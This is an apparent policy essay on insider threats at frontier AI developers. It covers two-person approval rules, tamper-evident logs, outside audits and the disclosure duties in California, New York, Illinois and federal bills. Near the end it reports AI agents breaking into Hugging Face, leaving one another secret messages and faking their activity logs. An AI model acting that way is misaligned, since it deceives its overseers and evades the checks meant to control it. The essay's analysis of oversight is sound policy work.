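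Fear of dismissal can weaken a two-person approval rule more than friendship can. If the executive's power to dismiss approvers raises the share who would give in from 5% to 30%, both approvers give in 9% of the time. The executive could also replace anyone who refuses until the whole pool is compliant. A statute would therefore have to stop the executive from choosing who joins the pool, and from dismissing, demoting or reassigning approvers without the consent of someone independent.

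### Launch keys, bank vaults and executives who override controls

The best-known precedent is the control of nuclear weapons. In the United States, two officers staff each underground launch centre for land-based missiles. To launch a missile, they must turn separate switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The military applies a similar rule to maintenance, so that nobody is alone with a nuclear weapon.

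The two-person rule protects the weapons from a rogue officer but does not bind the president. A US president may consult advisers before ordering a launch but does not need anyone's agreement, and the secretary of defense has no veto. The officers check that the order is authentic and have a duty to refuse it if it is illegal, but the rule does not let them reject a launch because they think it unwise. An AI company would have the same weakness if it required two engineers to approve each other's work but let the chief executive order both of them to proceed.

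The usual justification for the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that an attack might leave only minutes to respond. Training a model takes weeks or months, and few companies need to remove a model's safeguards within minutes. An AI company therefore has much less reason to exempt its leader from needing a second person's approval.

Banks use the same idea under the name "dual control". Two employees may each know half of a vault's combination, or one may enter a large payment and another release it. In its 2023 post, Anthropic also cited the use of multi-person approval in manufacturing, food safety, medical devices and financial reporting.

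Banking also shows that adding honest approvers does not help if they all rely on the same misleading screen. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. The three people who approved the payment had all misunderstood the settings in the bank's software and believed that most of the money would stay in an internal account.

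Studies of fraud give some idea of how often people at the top get around controls. For *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed investigators about 1,921 cases they had worked on. The investigators said the main weakness was that someone overrode existing controls in 19% of cases, and that controls were lacking in 32%. The people who overrode controls were not always executives, but owners and executives committed about a fifth of all the frauds. Their frauds caused a median loss of $500,000, compared with $60,000 for those by ordinary employees.

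Accounting fraud provides more direct evidence about chief executives. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had alleged fraud at public companies between 1998 and 2007. The Commission named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both as involved to some extent in 89% of them. Both samples include only frauds that came to light, so they don't show what share of all executives override controls, and neither study tested a two-person rule for AI models. They do suggest that a safeguard that assumes leaders are honest would miss many of the worst cases.

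### Security levels and developers' own policies

RAND's report sets out five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. The levels don't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

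At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve every complete copy of the weights. No more than 20 people may be able to make copies, and no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. At most 100 people may use another form of access that limits how much data they can take out. At SL4, changes to the software that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so that other staff can see and block them. SL4 also bars any one person or pair from physically reaching the computers that hold the weights without further approval.

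The limit of 20 is another reason to assign approvers at random. If only one member of that group is willing to collude, an executive who can choose the approvers will eventually find that person, but any two approvers drawn at random will include at least one who is unwilling.

These levels mainly protect weights from theft. RAND states that protecting models against tampering is outside the focus of its report. Some of the measures would still help prevent tampering, such as comparing security software with a protected master copy. But SL3 lets trusted researchers retrain a model through an approved interface as long as they cannot copy the weights. The engineers in the hidden-loyalty case could do all their work through that interface, because they never need to take anything out.

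Protecting models against theft can even conflict with protecting them against executives. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the methods behind AI models. Its central recommendation is to divide information so that few people know the whole. This makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to recognise a suspicious project. The paper describes its framework as descriptive, meaning that it estimates what a company would need to resist a given attacker but does not tell companies which level of security to choose. A legislature could borrow the measures but would have to decide which ones to require.

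Companies do not publish which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the company's model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Technical controls enforce these requirements, but Anthropic was still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

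The same document excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers these protections are meant to stop. Anthropic defines that group to include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The wider standard therefore does not promise to stop most of the people who use the two-party system. Anthropic (2026) dates the exclusion to 14 May 2025 in the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. Before then, the policy expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

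Anthropic has since raised its aims. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry extend this protection to insiders up to and including the chief executive. The policy distinguishes what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still puts the industry recommendations in a separate section. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) plans to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027 to make its weights and training harder to compromise.

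Other developers have adopted parts of the same approach. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that several people must approve access to storage holding its research models' weights. For models with certain dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

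A company can rewrite all of these policies. Anthropic, for example, can change its policy at any time, so the arrangement depends mainly on trust, as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded. Trust may be enough when the danger comes from a junior engineer, but a chief executive may be able to change the policy that is supposed to restrain them. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that holds even against senior executives, and want governments to require it through procurement terms, regulation and legislation.

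### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects. One is their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. "Internal parties" includes employees and executives, and "modification" includes retraining a model to favour somebody. The provision therefore covers theft and also tampering, which RAND's levels mostly do not cover.

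However, the provision covers only one or two of the five actions in the table above. A company need not describe under this heading how it protects its standing instructions, or who may switch off a safeguard that runs as separate software. The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could cover the weights of any model that the company has not published for download, which would include most commercial models. Or it could cover only the weights of models that the public cannot yet use, in which case the provision would stop applying to a model on the day it launched.

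In SB 53, as in hacking law, "unauthorized" does not cover actions the chief executive has the power to approve, and SB 53 does not require anyone else to approve them.

SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. Suppose one company writes in its framework that senior management approves changes to its model weights, and another writes that two randomly chosen employees must approve each change. If the chief executive of each company secretly retrains the main model with two engineers, the first company has arguably complied with its framework. The second has violated its own and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may also have made a false statement about its compliance, which the law separately forbids. Because stricter commitments carry greater legal risk, every company has a reason to promise less.

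The chief executive of the second company could also change the framework first. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require it to get approval or publish before acting. The executive could remove the two-approver rule on Monday, start the training run on Tuesday and publish the change weeks later. Readers might still not learn much, because the developer may redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must describe the nature of any redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

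A legal mandate would remove these choices. It might require two people, drawn at random from a pool the requester does not control, to approve each change to the weights of a frontier model in public or wide internal use before anyone makes it. Every large developer would have the same duty, and no chief executive could cancel it by editing a company document.

The case for SB 53's approach is that security methods change quickly. RAND expected its recommendations for AI-specific protections to change rapidly over the following years, and a statute that named particular tools would soon be out of date. Publishing a framework also lets customers and journalists compare companies. The framework that Anthropic published under the law covers how it protects its weights. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise practices that many developers already followed, but formalising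 those practices does little about dangers they don't address.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the US advocacy group ARI preferred the original, since-replaced version of New York's RAISE Act because it required reasonable safeguards. ARI also wanted federal agencies to be able to set standards and enforce them. That would address much of the worry about outdated rules. A statute could specify which actions need approval, how many people must approve them and how independent those people must be, and an agency could update the technical details.

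### Slower research, and code that nobody reads

Companies have good reason to fear delay, because their researchers change code all day. At SL3, RAND recommends that security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, and it acknowledges that this may cause a significant delay. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity. Some thought a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

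The staff time needed for approvals depends almost entirely on how many actions require them. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 AI agents made one change a day, and two people each spent ten minutes checking it, the company would need 1,250 people working eight hours a day on checks alone. If the rule instead covered 30 dangerous actions a month, and two approvers each spent two hours on every action, approvals would take 120 hours a month, less than one full-time job.

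The objection that human approval means little when AI writes most of the code is harder to answer. An approver may receive thousands of lines that no person wrote, with a summary by the same model that wrote them. Under pressure to keep up, most people would probably click "approve". Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. If the chief executive controls the models that write and explain a change, two honest approvers can misunderstand what they are approving, as the three people at Citibank did.

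Approvers of a few grave actions could take a day over each request. Without reading every line of code, they could ask who wants the change, what it is for, which data it uses and who will have access to the result. They could also check for omissions with a separate model that the requester's team had not trained or configured. A request to give five named people a version of the model without safeguards or monitoring is suspicious regardless of who wrote the code.

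Training data is harder to review. The engineers in the hidden-loyalty case could scatter a few thousand harmful examples through an enormous collection of text, and careful approvers might still approve it. The rule would not reliably detect the hidden loyalty, but it would at least force the engineers to lie about the data to people outside the scheme, which is riskier than saying nothing.

The approvers also have to be human beings. If an AI agent could count as an approver, an executive with authority over the agents could give one approval and have an agent give the other. Writing "person" in a statute would not rule this out, because in law the word usually includes companies, and a company might try to approve a request through its software. Drafters should write "natural person", the legal term for a human being.

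If the rule covers only grave actions, insiders may be tempted to disguise them. An executive could divide one large private run into twenty smaller ones, each just below the threshold, or call a change to the main model an experiment. The statute should count related runs together and require approval again when a model that began as an experiment goes into wider use.

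## Records that insiders cannot alter, and the auditors who read them

Approvers can collude, and honest ones can misunderstand what they are approving. A reliable record of what people did to a model can help someone else discover misuse later, and an insider who expects this may not try. But insiders must not be able to alter the record, and someone they do not control has to read it.

### How chained codes reveal a deleted entry

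A tamper-evident log is a record of actions designed so that later deletions or changes can be detected. An administrator with enough access can still erase an entry, but cannot hide the erasure. Each entry usually includes a code computed from the entry itself and the previous entry's code.

In a toy version, a log records how many hours of computing each job used. Each entry's code comes from multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the job's hours, and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses 7 as the previous code.

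| Entry | Job | Hours | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test of a new chatbot | 40 | 3 × 7 + 40 = 61 | 61 |
| 2 | Bug fix | 12 | 3 × 61 + 12 = 195 | 95 |
| 3 | Private run for an executive | 900 | 3 × 95 + 900 = 1,185 | 85 |
| 4 | Routine backup | 25 | 3 × 85 + 25 = 280 | 80 |

If the executive deletes entry 3, the backup comes straight after the bug fix, and its code should be 10, because 3 × 95 + 25 = 310. The log still has 80, so anyone who repeats the sums will notice. The executive could also change the 80 to 10, making the shortened log consistent. This would fool a reader who had only the log, but not an auditor who had written down the code 80 the evening before. The protection therefore depends on an outsider holding the latest code, which is enough to protect every earlier entry.

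The toy version is easy to cheat, because changing 900 hours to 100 gives the same code. Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces codes 256 binary digits long. These functions are designed to make it infeasible to find a substitute entry with the same code.

Website security already relies on similar logs. Certificates prove a website's identity, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new ones to appear in public tamper-evident logs. By checking such logs, Google discovered in September 2015 that Symantec, a company that issued certificates, had created one for google.com without Google's permission.

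A chain of codes cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded or correct an entry that was false from the start. The computers should therefore write each entry automatically before they carry out the action.

### What to record, and who should hold a copy

To expose the hidden-loyalty case, a log would have to record who started each training run, what code and data it used, and which versions of the model went in and came out. An investigator could then trace the released model back through each run. If the engineers left the secret run out of the log, the released version would have no recorded origin. The company would also have to keep the data itself, because a hash can prove that a file is unchanged but does not reveal its contents.

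The team in the private-use case doesn't change the model, so the evidence is in its queries. For unreleased or unrestricted models, the log should include each request and reply, the account that made the request, and the safeguards in force. The executive might run a copy of the model with this logging switched off, but the copy would still use computing power. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. If recorded jobs and idle time account for 225,000 of them, somebody has to explain the other 15,000, enough to run 625 chips all day.

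The instruction-change case needs only a record of every live version of the system prompt, with its author, time and approvers. The open-direction case has no secret to expose.

A chief executive can give orders to the company's administrators, so somebody whom the executive cannot instruct, dismiss or stop paying must hold a copy. The log's latest verification code reveals nothing about the entries, so the company's computers could send it every hour to an auditor, a regulator and a committee of the board. A saved code can prove that somebody destroyed records but cannot restore them, so an outside custodian could also store an encrypted copy of the whole log. The auditor and the board committee could each hold part of the key, so that neither could read the log alone and the executive could not stop them from reading it together.

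### The hidden exemption at FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was an FTX customer. FTX's software normally stopped customers from withdrawing money they did not have. Gary Wang, a cofounder, testified that in 2019 Bankman-Fried told him and another engineer, Nishad Singh, to exempt Alameda. They added a setting called "allow_negative", which let Alameda's balance fall below zero, and later gave the firm a credit line of $65 billion. On 31 July 2019, the day the setting was added, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was like everyone else's.

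FTX's code management system kept earlier versions of the code, with their dates and authors. Prosecutors showed the jury the relevant lines in October 2023. Other lines showed that FTX used a random number to calculate the published size of its insurance fund. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried the following month.

An accurate record of the exemption had therefore existed for more than three years while customers' money disappeared, but nobody independent of the founder read it. FTX had no independent board that might have ordered a search. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later accused Prager Metis, which audited FTX, of failing to understand the risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda. The firm settled without admitting or denying this. According to The Wall Street Journal, employees of LedgerX, a company FTX had bought, found Alameda's special treatment in 2022 and told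 their superiors, and the head of their team later lost her job.

The hidden-loyalty case is similar in that a founder and two engineers secretly favour one party in a product that supposedly treats everyone alike. But an AI auditor would have a harder job, because nobody can read a loyalty in a model's weights the way a programmer who came across "allow_negative" could soon work out what it did. The auditor would have to look for it in the training data and the records of each run.

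Similarly, AI companies already have many records that nobody reads, including nearly all of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag.

### Record duties in finance and in the state laws

US securities law requires public companies to keep books that accurately reflect their transactions, and it prohibits anyone from knowingly falsifying those books or circumventing the company's accounting controls. Breaking these rules is illegal even if nobody loses money. A similar rule for AI would make it illegal for a chief executive to have an engineer leave a training run out of the log, even if the model never harmed anybody.

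The SEC's rules for stockbrokers are more specific about the form of records. A broker that keeps electronic records must either store them so that nobody can overwrite or erase them, or keep a trail of all changes and deletions, showing when each was made and by whom. Brokers must keep some records for three years and others for six. A senior officer or an outside party must promise to give the SEC access to the records. An AI statute should require an outside party, since the officer might be one of the insiders.

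Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to 20 years. An executive who doctored a log only to fool an auditor required by state law might not be committing this crime, because no federal agency would be involved. The Act also led to rules against officers misleading a public company's auditors.

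The three state AI laws impose much weaker record-keeping duties. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the redacted text for five years. Illinois also requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. These duties cover what a company wrote about its practices, but not its records of training, internal queries or computing use. An executive who wiped the log of a secret training run would not violate them, though if the company had promised in its own framework to keep such logs, it might violate that framework.

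In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar gap because oversight begins too late without records made at the time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes part of the way by calling for developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation would be useful to have in advance, but it would contain an argument that the run is safe, not a record of who did what.

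### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Each must hire a third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms may qualify, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

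Law firms disagree about what the auditor tests. Latham & Watkins describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes one limited to the requirements for the developer's safety framework. Under the broader reading, an auditor would also check whether the company had reported its critical safety incidents. Under either reading, the auditor would not have to decide whether the framework is good enough.

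The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could make a tamper-evident log ineffective. If the auditor cannot take away even the log's latest code, next year's auditor will have nothing to compare with the log.

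The independence rules forbid the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire another firm the next year. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have a committee of independent directors choose their financial auditor. Illinois has no such requirement for audits of AI developers, so a chief executive could choose the firm that will examine the chief executive's own conduct.

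The most useful part of the audit for catching insiders is a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. An honest auditor could report that the chief executive can overrule all of them. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The state therefore does not automatically see what the company removed.

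Some companies may have safety auditors well before 2028. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reported that the companies agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in a letter for mandatory, independent audits because voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

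### Licensed verifiers and resident examiners

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's, but explicitly gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. It would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

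Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". The Commerce Department would license these organizations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the AI industry. A verifier's report would have to describe any serious limit on the verifier's access. A verifier that learned an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the department. The department could order an extra assessment at any time.

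The bill gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. So a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. This could happen if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act on its recommendations.

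*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would go further and station federal examiners inside the companies. It cites as models federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon's practice of placing staff in contractors' factories. The document names no author, so it is hard to judge how much political support the idea has.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act verifier (July text) | Resident examiners (November proposal) |
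|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | A firm that the company hires | A licensed firm that the company hires | Federal examiners |
| What they judge | Compliance with the law or the framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use | Whether safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse |
| When | Once a year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Continuously, while the company builds its models |
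| Who receives the full findings | The company | The company and the Commerce Department at the same time | Not specified |

Examiners based inside the building could notice things that someone who visits once a year would miss, such as a project that nobody will discuss or a team that has suddenly obtained a large share of the chips. The company would also not choose or pay them. But the proposal limits their work strictly to national security and excludes business decisions. A chief executive could try to keep them out of a secret project by calling it commercial, although the proposal also promises them full access to facilities and models.

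Experience in banking suggests that placing examiners on site is not enough. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades from its London office, although its main federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports to the regulator. Examiners at an AI company would need to take the logs directly from the computers instead of waiting for the company to send them.

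Resident examiners may also become too friendly with the staff they see every day. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant. In a fictional scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, resident examiners follow a model's development for months, but a separate federal team tests the model before the company uses it internally. That team tests for the same kind of risk at every developer, so it has less reason to become attached to any one company.

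Congress had not passed any of these ideas by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the original bill, released a revised FRONTIER Act in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, and it was aimed at laws like the one in Illinois. The revised version does not override stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers, as does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* also describes a report, commissioned by California's governor,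 that proposed independent monitors at AI companies.

### Whether an audit would find a secret loyalty

A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised, so it can be no stricter than the company's own framework. If the framework requires two randomly chosen approvers, the auditor can ask to see their approvals, and the conspirators in the hidden-loyalty case would have to forge them or deceive the approvers. A company whose framework leaves approval to senior management, or promises nothing about hidden loyalties, could pass every audit even if its model had one.

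The choice of sample matters too. Suppose a company makes 2,000 training changes in a year and the auditor examines 60 of them at random. If one change introduced the loyalty, the auditor has a 3% chance of picking it. An auditor who examined every change to the few models in wide use would reach it, but might still overlook harmful examples hidden in the training data.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could ask the better question of whether a company's controls would stop its own chief executive. But they would assess only safeguards against catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws, so a loyalty that only slanted the model's advice towards the executive's companies would fall outside their task. The bill covers some attacks that the state laws miss, because it adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause, which applies even if people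 supervise the model. In the private-use case, a verifier could therefore ask whether the team might use the model to build a cyber weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Financial auditing gives little reason to expect auditors to catch dishonest leaders by themselves. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds covered in *Occupational Fraud 2024*, and external audits only 3%. Those frauds included many small thefts by junior staff, which external auditors do not usually look for. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) offers a closer comparison because it covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, employees 17% and the press 13%.

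These figures cover only known frauds, and they leave out any that executives never attempted because they expected an audit. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The estimate is based on extra frauds discovered after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. These discoveries are an argument for changing AI developers' auditors every few years, and for not letting the chief executive choose the replacement.

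Auditors also fail when they accept evidence from the people they are checking. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years not checked directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. An auditor who receives an AI developer's log from the chief executive's staff is in a similar position, unless the auditor can check the log against a code that somebody else has kept.

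US auditing standards require financial auditors to consider, in every audit, the risk that management has overridden the company's controls, and to test accounting entries for signs of this even when they suspect no one. Illinois could require the same of AI auditors. They would pick out training runs with unusual secrecy, missing data or few participants, and test the finished model for favouritism towards likely beneficiaries, as Kwon and colleagues suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits, the highest involving continuous checks that can withstand deception by the company. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them,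 so even auditors with good access may fall behind.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the security of the logs

A complete log of internal queries would also record what employees ask about their health, their pay and their bosses. A chief executive who could search it might find out who was drafting a complaint to a regulator. Access to the log should therefore require approval from more than one person, and the system should record every search. The logging duty could cover only unreleased and unrestricted models and exclude ordinary office use of public chatbots.

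Privacy law may require a company to delete some of this material, especially for staff in Europe. A tamper-evident log can allow deletion if its chain uses a hash of each entry instead of the entry's text. The company can then erase the text and keep the hash, so readers can still verify the chain and see that text is missing. The system should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. Deletion also needs its own approval rule, because insiders could otherwise use privacy as an excuse to remove evidence.

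The risk to trade secrets is a stronger objection. Records of training data and methods would help a rival build a similar model, and the queries might include working instructions for a cyberattack. A thief could find all of this in one place, and every outside copy creates another target. An auditor who works for several developers might also leak one company's methods to another.

Most of this danger comes from the contents of the log rather than the codes that protect it. A statute could therefore let the company keep the full text in a locked system on its premises, where auditors would read it, and require it to send only the latest code outside every hour. An insider could then destroy the evidence by destroying the system. An encrypted copy with an outside custodian would reduce that risk but add another target for thieves. The extra copy is easiest to justify for records of changes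 to the main models and of the use of versions without safeguards, because these records are few and losing them would matter most.

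## What developers must tell the government about internal use

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an outside audit, and not before 2028. Otherwise, state officials mostly know about a model that never leaves the company only what the company tells them. The laws provide for four kinds of disclosure: published safety frameworks, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, incident reports, and, in New York and Illinois, filings that name the company's owners. The texts from the California Legislature, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly set these terms for large developers:

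| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has happened | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has happened |
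| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Published frameworks

Besides the security of unreleased weights, an SB 53 framework must cover three subjects relevant to insider risk. A developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and what governance practices ensure that staff follow these procedures. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where California's word is "approaches".

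None of the laws defines extensive internal use. The executive in the private-use case could argue that five people working with an unreleased model do not use it extensively, so the company never has to carry out the review it promised.

Outsiders who read a framework carefully can find weaknesses in it, but they can't tell whether anyone has exploited them. For example, if senior management approves all changes to the weights, the chief executive in the hidden-loyalty case would face no independent check. If executives may exempt a team from monitoring, the private-use case might happen.

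Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Outsiders can check these reports. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In the private-use case, the model stays inside the company and needs no transparency report, so a watchdog would have nothing to check. In the hidden-loyalty case, the company would publish a report, but the staff who wrote it would not know about the loyalty.

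### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

The summaries are the only regular reports to the state about models the public never sees. In California, developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, through a secure portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The duty covers a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarise, unless its own framework promised an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a reporting duty of this kind gives companies an incentive to skip risk assessments or do them less rigorously. The laws also don't specify what a summary must contain.

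In the hidden-loyalty case, the safety staff would honestly report the risks they knew about, which would not include the loyalty. The private-use case is a little more promising, because those staff might know that a version without safeguards exists and who is allowed to use it. A thorough summary could include this, but it would not have to include what the team was doing unless somebody had assessed that work as a catastrophic risk.

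Timing is another problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists reliance on checks at fixed points in time as one of the gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight. If a company completes its assessment on 31 March and the executive's team starts work on 1 April, the team has three months before the next summary is due. In California the team could have longer, because the developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable.

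California restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and exempts them from public records requests. Its law expressly lets officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention forwarding the summaries. New York lets its office share both the reports and the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like California's confusing, since the federal government usually has the central role in handling threats to national security. However, a company will write more candidly if its rivals cannot read the summaries.

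### Incident reports

California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, while the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can start as soon as the company has good reason to believe one has occurred. If a company's investigators had good reason to believe on 1 March that a model had deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, and confirmed it on 19 March, New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 19 March and so had until 3 April. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law has the 72-hour deadline. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the company must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

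A report can be very short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a brief description. The reporting forms in all three states must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The company does not have to name the person who gave the order.

Faster reporting would rarely help against insiders, because most of what they do does not count as a critical safety incident. The hidden loyalty or the private team's work would normally count only if it had already caused serious harm or the model had dangerously deceived the company's monitors.

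The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed how narrow the definition is. Nobody was injured, so only the clause on deception could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met every condition of that clause. It was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve their task, and even less clear that the break-in demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether those conditions are met.

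At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published evidence that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack. The faked logs considerably strengthen the case for deception, but they do not show whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. California's attorney general has announced an investigation. OpenAI now wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

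If hundreds of agents can attack another company without triggering a report under this rule, an executive who secretly directs one model is unlikely to trigger one either.
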